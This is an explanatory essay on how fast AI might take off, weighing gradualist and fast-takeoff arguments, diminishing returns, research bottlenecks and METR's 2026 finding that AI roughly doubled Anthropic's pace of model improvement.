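People who predict a slow takeoff can disagree with one another as much as they disagree with Yudkowsky. Some expect AI to transform the world within a few years, in many visible steps instead of one leap. Others expect lasting obstacles, because ideas get harder to find, experiments take time, and hospitals and offices can take decades to change how they work. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of this view in which superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI can fully automate research. That outcome would contradict Paul Christiano's forecast of rapid but gradual change, so evidence of lasting obstacles counts against his forecast as well as Yudkowsky's.

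### A slightly worse version comes first

A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) applies this to AI. Before anyone has AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will have AI that is slightly worse at it, and before that, AI that only helps a little. Christiano expects a system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one to be nearly as powerful, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

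Suppose four successive systems speed up AI research by 10 per cent, 50 per cent, threefold and tenfold, and every leading company soon has each of the first three. The company that builds the tenfold system competes with rivals that already work at three times the human pace, so its advantage is a little over threefold. By then the earlier systems would also have changed the economy, and governments would have had some practice dealing with them.

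A takeoff of this kind could still be over quickly. Davidson measures takeoff as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year and an 80 per cent chance that it takes less than ten years. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though it has no sudden jumps.

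Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain, which achieves far more than a chimpanzee's after only a few million years of separate evolution. If intelligence has some crucial ingredient, AI might achieve little until it has that ingredient and then improve rapidly. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so easy improvements to that ability remained. AI companies try to make every model useful and would look for such improvements early.

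Some technologies do have a threshold. A lump of uranium slightly too small for a chain reaction doesn't explode at all. Brian Tomasik, who defends a soft takeoff in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepts that nuclear weapons may be the closest precedent for a single step that transforms a country's position, but thinks they may be an outlier.

Whether AI has thresholds depends partly on how people measure its abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite 2023 research in which apparent jumps in language models' abilities became smooth improvement when scored more finely. Suppose a model calculates ten-digit numbers and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 80 to 99 per cent. The share of numbers it gets entirely right then rises from 11 to 90 per cent. The skill improved gradually, as Christiano would expect. But a bank can use only numbers that are entirely right, so a modest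 improvement in the skill could make a nearly useless model valuable.

Christiano's view is also less likely to pass his own economic test if explosive growth is close. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2031, output would have to double between January 2027 and January 2031 to pass, growing far faster than it did in 2026. A comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. His claim about AI research could still be true, because slightly worse systems could speed up work inside AI companies for years without raising world output much.

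### Many skills and a whole economy

Robin Hanson was the leading gradualist before Christiano. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano's essay revisits some of Hanson's old arguments and adds new ones. Hanson saw intelligence as many separate skills, and drew on his own experience to support this view. Tomasik quotes him recalling that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. On this view, a project could learn much faster than its rivals only by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team.

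Yudkowsky answers that people learn farming, algebra and aviation with the same kind of brain. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, because a fairly simple neural network had replaced a lot of specialised knowledge about Go. One board game wasn't conclusive, but language models have since strengthened his case, because the same basic design can draft contracts, write software and prove theorems without a separate module for each. Hanson's point about details has held up better, since developers still improve these models through many small changes to their data and training. But a company with thousands of AI researchers could work on hundreds of details at once, so progress need not be slow even if it requires many improvements.

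Hanson also doubts that more capable designers always bring faster progress. Better computers made engineers more productive for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up, because chips became harder to design. Yudkowsky again answers that the engineers' own brains stayed the same.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall gives another reason to doubt that one AI system could leave everyone behind. To become a world power by improving itself, it would have to outpace the whole world economy, with its billions of people, its factories and its natural resources. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy whatever else it needed. An AI company that made its own chips, for example, would probably fall behind one that bought them from an experienced manufacturer.

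Bostrom replies that the rest of the world has more research capacity than any single project but devotes little of it to improving that project's system. Tomasik thinks the dispute depends on how many people it takes to make a given amount of progress. About 15 people built IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, in roughly four years, but they used tools that millions of others had helped to create. Tomasik thinks a system able to take over the world would require a much larger advance than Watson did.

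Hall's argument is mainly about whether AI progress would be concentrated in one company. If many companies sell AI to one another and to chipmakers, the whole economy could speed up without any one company outpacing it.

### Tomasik's replies to Bostrom

Tomasik also answers Bostrom's other reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, though he says he is playing devil's advocate and that Bostrom might be right. One of those reasons is that a single crucial insight could lead to a sudden leap in AI. Tomasik replies that he knows of no AI advance that has brought so large a jump. Neural networks developed in stages over decades, and he thinks a groundbreaking method might halve a system's error rate, which could be worth a fortune but is far less than a thousandfold gain.

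Tomasik didn't expect an AI to make a sudden gain from reading the internet either, because developers would already have given internet text to an earlier version that could read only as well as a six-year-old. Language models have since developed as he expected, with developers training even weak early versions on internet text.

Human-level AI might also attract a surge in spending. Tomasik guessed that spending could rise by a factor of 10 or perhaps 50, but he expected the increase to begin well before AI reached human level, because companies and armed forces would notice systems that were getting close. Spending has already surged, as he expected. Sarma and colleagues put the combined AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. A further fiftyfold increase would bring it to at least $15 trillion, more than a tenth of world output,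 so a sudden rise on that scale when AI reaches human level is now hard to imagine.

Bostrom also expected more researchers to join. Tomasik pointed out that newcomers need years of experience before they can do leading work. This is true of people, but a company with enough chips can copy an AI that already has that experience in minutes.

The same advantage weakens Tomasik's reply about self-improvement. He argues that it is easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent, so progress should be fastest while people are still far ahead of their machines. But he accepts that an AI system thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person could be worth 10,000 engineers, if the work divides up well, and he calls speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to people. Hanson expects faster minds to bring a single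 jump in output, but not necessarily faster growth afterwards. Tomasik notes that such a jump could still radically change the balance of power between people and machines.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he rejects the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model extended the population growth of the time and predicted that the world's population, now a little over 8 billion, would be infinite by 2026.

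Thorstad expects AI progress to slow partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going increased 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

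But new drugs don't create more drug researchers, whereas better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth model behind the case for a software explosion already includes diminishing returns, and progress in it still accelerates if r is above 1. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law illustrate this. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research increased 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research brought about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last.

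This calculation doesn't show that r is above 1 for AI software, or that it would stay there. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, who worked at the start of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available. We can't infer from the returns to research in one period what they will be after AI has improved a thousandfold.

Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he uses this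 against Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance would fall rapidly as AI improved. Thorstad takes the record as evidence that it has been rising.

However, whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings in chess and Go are designed so that a 400-point lead gives odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to find a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. Task length has since become a candidate. By Jack Clark's figures, the length of task that models can complete half the time rose more than a thousandfold between 2022 and 2026. Neither odds nor task length measures intelligence directly, so these trends can't show whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

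*Rebooting the singularity*, a defence against recent philosophical critics, starts from a more modest hypothesis, that technological progress will be rapid for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. This hypothesis doesn't require intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude, so Thorstad's argument is weaker against it. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. AI might surpass the best people in most fields before the returns fell very far.

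### Bottlenecks

Even if ideas remain plentiful, one slow step can delay a whole project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work by a factor of 100. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other 10 days of work take as long as before. The project therefore takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times faster. Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can never make the whole process more than ten times faster.

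| Share of work that stays at its old speed | Overall speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Limit, however fast the rest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A speed-up of 9 times would still fit ten years of research into about 13 months, so a bottleneck of this size wouldn't keep takeoff slow. AI might also shorten the slow part. If it halved those 10 days by skipping experiments whose results it could predict, the project would take 5.9 days and the overall speed-up would be about 17 times. A slow takeoff requires bottlenecks that affect much of the work or that AI can't easily reduce.

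Computing power for experiments may be such a bottleneck in AI research. A company with enough chips for 100 large experiments a week can still run only 100 after replacing 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, faster thinking alone can at most double its pace. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson argue, but some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers can't always avoid large experiments. Economists have only recently begun to estimate how strongly computing power limits AI research.

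Building and testing things in the physical world can be slower still. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires mines, manufacturing plants and power supplies, and doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. In medicine, a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to follow patients for five years, even if a faster computer helps researchers choose the drug, recruit patients and analyse the results.

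### How much intelligence can save on experiments

If the number of experiments is limited, a more intelligent researcher can still gain by choosing better ones. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to put a limit on this gain. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher choosing which hypothesis to test from a large pool. With probability q, the researcher picks the best one available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, with a chance p of finding a useful one, where p is the share of useful hypotheses in the pool. The total chance of picking a useful hypothesis is

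q + (1 − q) × p

Suppose q is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence, and 5 per cent of hypotheses are useful. The ordinary researcher picks a useful one 14.5 per cent of the time and the superintelligence 90.5 per cent, about six times as often. The advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

Luuk then simulated researchers making a series of discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. In a version meant to represent physical science, each test took 100 units of time. The ordinary researcher needed an average of 8,753 units to make every discovery within reach, and the superintelligence needed 979. In the digital version, where each test took one unit, the ordinary researcher needed about 90 units and the superintelligence about 10.5. If a unit is a day, the superintelligence would finish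 the physical work in under three years instead of 24, and the digital work in a week and a half instead of three months. Even a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis would need about two and a half years for the physical work.

The limit of nine comes from the values Luuk chose for q. He didn't measure how well human scientists choose hypotheses. When he lowered q to 0.009 for the weaker researcher, the limit rose to 100, and the superintelligence finished the simulated physical work about 55 times as fast.

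In Luuk's simulation, each test also takes a fixed time, however intelligent the researcher is. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later tests, which the simulation leaves out. The history of genetics suggests that this omission matters. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, but a laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. A superintelligence might spend its first year inventing better instruments and save much more time afterwards.

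The simulated researchers also perform one test at a time, and each test only accepts or rejects one hypothesis. In practice, researchers can answer thousands of questions with a single run of a DNA sequencer, and a thousand laboratories can test different materials in the same week. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel often doesn't shorten the wait for a decisive result, especially when each experiment depends on the last. This reply works well for a five-year clinical trial, but less well for a search through a million materials that laboratories can test separately.

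Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could work out a lot from little evidence, so it might need fewer experiments. Luuk answers with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists correctly predicted from theory in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. People can sometimes act on a well-supported prediction before an experiment confirms it, but a regulator would be reckless to approve a drug on that basis.

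Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker where computers can run the tests, because those tests can be very fast. Much of AI research can be tested this way, although large training runs still take weeks or months. His model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing would lag behind a software takeoff than to the claim that the software takeoff itself would be slow.

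### AI as normal technology

AI's spread through society may take longer still. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for large effects. They argue that AI methods, useful products and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. A laboratory can announce a better model every few months, while a hospital may need years to buy a product based on one, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

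One of their examples is a program the American company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but when hospitals used it, it missed about two-thirds of cases. People have good reason to adopt such tools slowly when a failure can kill someone.

Even a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, as electricity did. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The largest gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Sarma and colleagues note that economists see a similar pattern in other technologies, which take years of investment and reorganisation before any improvement appears in national statistics.

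The evidence about AI is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but Sarma and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. People can sign up for a chatbot in a minute, but reorganising a tax office around AI takes years. AI was also far less capable during the Danish study than in late 2026, and even a technology that later transforms the economy can be expected to start slowly.

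People who expect faster diffusion argue that a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption. A system that learned on the job as well as a new employee might fit into an office without anyone redesigning the office first. It could also write training materials, connect old databases and find its own mistakes. It would still need permission to prescribe drugs or decide court cases, and voters or trade unions might oppose it even if it worked well.

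Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that their forecast has limits. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

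Such an explosion could begin inside an AI company, where few of the usual obstacles to adoption apply. The company needs no regulator's approval to let a model write its training code, its staff already understand the tools, and most mistakes waste computing time without injuring anyone. Anthropic's rapid move to AI-written code is an example. Slow adoption by hospitals and tax offices is therefore poor evidence that takeoff will be slow. Sarma and colleagues report that some people find rapid progress inside laboratories especially worrying when adoption elsewhere is slow, because outsiders would see little of what the systems could do.

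The argument about diffusion holds for changes that require widespread adoption, but a bank that refuses to buy an AI system can still be attacked by criminals who use one.

Slow diffusion could also delay takeoff indirectly, because AI companies need money from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. If most firms took twenty years to adopt AI, sales might not pay for the next generation of data centres. A takeoff that depended on many more chips would slow down, but one that needed only better software could continue on existing chips.

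## Evidence on how fast AI is improving AI

A takeoff that needed only better software would begin inside AI companies, which hold most of the evidence about it. Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on published test scores and whatever the companies chose to reveal. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

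Even if METR is right, the speed-up may not last. AI could double the pace of research once, by taking over routine work, without setting off an intelligence explosion. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one still disagree about how widely progress has accelerated, how much of the acceleration is due to AI, whether returns to research are high enough to sustain it, and whether a shortage of chips will stop it.

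### Whether progress has accelerated

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

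The main evidence left in the public version is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index to combine many tests into one score. The index statistically estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that have taken few of the same tests. Anthropic's variant also includes tests that are not public, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos #3*.

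METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the method, tests and models, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

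The estimate depends heavily on a few recent models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026 and had not been released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose as newer models entered the data, from at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because METR included the unreleased models.

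The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic produced Claude Mythos with a much larger training run than its earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 20. If a larger run supplied 6 of those 20 points, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord estimates that Anthropic's underlying pace is also about 1.4 times its old one.

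METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. This only partly answers Ord, because a company can add computing power at a steady rate and still use a lot of it at once on a single large model. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence it was allowed to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the finding more seriously, but outsiders cannot check whether that was justified. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined METR's result as far as public data allowed, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

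Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August it told the public that the speed-up was still below 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version of its report, where its central estimate was just under 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

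On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A company about to sell shares may benefit from appearing to accelerate, but crossing a safety threshold also brings costs and scrutiny, so Anthropic's incentives do not all favour exaggeration.

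### Why public and internal figures differ

The best publicly available models have improved more steadily. The highest score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year when GPT-5 came out, the highest score would have reached about 180 by September 2026.

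But "near trend" depends partly on the starting point. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5, the best score rose by only 11 or 12 points a year, and the following year was about 1.4 times as fast. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but either way the industry's best models have sped up less than Anthropic's.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. If the best score in the industry rises by 14 points every year, and a company that has always been 10 points behind catches up within a year, that company gains 24 points. This is about 1.7 times its usual gain, although the industry's best score has not accelerated. Ramez Naam made this argument about Mythos in the spring, when he converted its scores to Epoch's scale and found that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead.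 Mowshowitz thinks it is still right to compare Claude with earlier versions of Claude, because the weaknesses that lowered their scores should affect Mythos too. METR considers catching up possible but also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

Catching up can explain a company's rapid progress only until it takes the lead. If Anthropic stays ahead and keeps up its pace through 2027, the industry's best score will have to rise faster too.

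Public figures also lag behind internal ones. If a company always waits six months before releasing a model, the public sees the same acceleration as its staff, but six months later. A speed-up in autumn 2026 might therefore not appear on Epoch's index until spring 2027, or later if companies start to hold back their strongest models for longer.

METR's best-known public measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time, can't establish how fast AI is improving AI. Its tasks have become too easy for the best models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. An apparent acceleration could therefore be due to chance. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are all in software.

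Both of METR's measures also rely on tasks with clear answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measures with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their companies. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would have predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. So progress on tests at one company could have doubled while progress on ordinary research tasks at another was much slower.

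METR acknowledges that its index may overstate progress because it covers tasks whose results can be checked. It also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, which METR uses as the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. But the index can also understate progress. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to settle famous open problems.

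### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. By that estimate, if the company now works at twice its old speed, it would work at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

Part of the argument rules out other causes. METR does not think faster growth in computing power is the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it lasted. The timing also seems to fit, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

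But the early part of the acceleration is poor evidence that AI caused it. When Anthropic described Mythos in the spring of 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, after interviewing them to check that AI had not helped significantly. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80 per cent estimate is for October 2026, after Anthropic's staff had spent months working with stronger models.

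Those staff mostly use AI as an assistant. One of them told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. By Anthropic's own count, the share of research that Claude does from start to finish rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. Humans still supervise this work. METR expects such independent work to matter more soon.

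In informal polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because individual productivity doesn't measure how fast the company progresses. A 12-fold gain for individuals could mean a much smaller gain for the company. For example, if AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the company's work and no faster at the rest, the company would move about twice as fast overall. In the growth model, if λ, the exponent for research effort, is 0.5, then 12 times as much effort makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

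People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has since improved too much for the experiment to show how useful it is in late 2026, but the result is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In a 2026 METR survey on AI use, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR (2026) suspects this is because they knew about the experiment. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording.

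Counting code avoids relying on self-reports, but it can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code to its software each day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project still needs the same amount of code. Even if AI made coding instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people now use AI to write a lot of code they would not have thought worth writing before, and much of it may be less valuable.

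### Whether returns to research are above 1

An acceleration caused by AI can fade. In the growth model for a software explosion, suppose that λ is 0.5 and that each doubling of software efficiency halves a fixed team's pace. AI assistance equivalent to quadrupling the research team would double the pace of progress. If the assistance then stopped improving, one doubling of efficiency would return the pace to its starting level. Here r, the returns to research, is 0.5, below the break-even value of 1, yet the early months would look much like METR's finding.

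Researchers can estimate r for software as they do for Moore's law, by comparing growth in research effort with growth in efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch, applies such methods to several fields. It estimates r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. A software explosion would die away if AI research resembled chess programming, but would keep accelerating if it resembled computer vision.

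For AI research itself, Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They averaged over this whole range to estimate that an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one. The range is wide enough that it is uncertain whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Past growth in computing power makes the estimates harder to interpret. In a hypothetical case, a company's research staff doubles twice, its computing power for experiments doubles four times, and its software efficiency also doubles four times. If staff growth accounts for the whole gain, two doublings of effort produced four of efficiency, and r is 2. But if staff and computing power matter equally, total effort doubled three times, and each doubling produced one and a third doublings of efficiency. AI systems doing the research on a fixed supply of chips could increase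 only the staff half of that effort. Each doubling of their number would then produce only two-thirds of a doubling in efficiency, which is below the break-even point.

Naam calculates that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which puts him at the pessimistic end. If it is five times too weak, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring a further 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and the total would level off at about 12.5 per cent. He made this calculation in September, before METR's study. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused most of the increase, such weak feedback is harder to believe, unless most of the gain came from handing routine coding to AI, which a company can do only once.

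METR did not see strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. This evidence is relevant because it comes from AI research itself rather than from chess or image recognition. But METR has not published a value of r, and one year of faster progress is too little to show how much harder the next improvements will be.

### Whether bottlenecks limit the speed-up

How much a million AI researchers could achieve without more chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. This is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A high value means one can easily replace the other. A value of zero means research needs them in fixed proportions, just as each bus needs one driver.

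The table shows what different values imply when a company adds AI researchers but no chips, assuming staff and chips matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research done with 10 times as many researchers | Research done with 100 times as many | Limit, however many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
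| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the mix changed as the price of computing power fell relative to wages. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for a software explosion. Their second model accounted for the growth of useful experiments along with the largest models, which means a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run ten times as many experiments of the size it needs. This model gave an elasticity of about zero. The same data can therefore support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

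Research on the sources of past progress gives some support to the view that the size of experiments matters. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the move from an older kind of network to the transformer. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated such changes. But once someone has found one, a theory of how its benefits grow could help AI researchers spot the next more cheaply.

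METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments and data, and saw none likely to prevent further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also removed METR's detailed analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

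A twelve-month horizon matters more for a fast takeoff than for a slow one. If Anthropic has no serious bottleneck before the end of 2027, its research could speed up much more by then. The finding is weak evidence about the 2030s, when the main difficulty might be expanding chip production or the electricity supply.

### What researchers expect

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median respondent put the chance at 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the most cited researchers in the sample, the medians were 5 and 50 per cent. In 2022, AI Impacts asked a similar question about machines vastly better than people at all professions, and the median answers were 10 and 60 per cent.

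Its 2023 survey asked instead about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of the researchers thought the argument for it had about an even chance or better of being broadly right. All these answers show that researchers have long taken a fast takeoff seriously without considering it the most likely outcome, but they predate the coding agents that now do much of the work at AI companies.

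METR's study has changed some specialists' minds. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and he regards the study as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within a year. Both men work on the dangers of AI and were already worried, so their reactions can't replace a new survey. Greenblatt's change of mind is informative mainly because he had made a numerical forecast that turned out to be too low.

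### Observations that would favour each side

Some of the disagreements should become easier to settle during 2027:

| What to observe | Result that would favour a fast takeoff | Result that would favour a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best public score on Epoch's index | Grows much faster than 16 points a year as companies release the models of late 2026 | Keeps growing by about 14 to 16 points a year |
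| Anthropic's pace while it leads the industry | Rises well above twice the old rate | Falls back once there is no gap to close |
| Software progress at a company with few new chips | Continues at the same speed or accelerates | Slows as researchers wait to run experiments |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes reliably | Grows as quickly as on tests | Falls further behind the tests |
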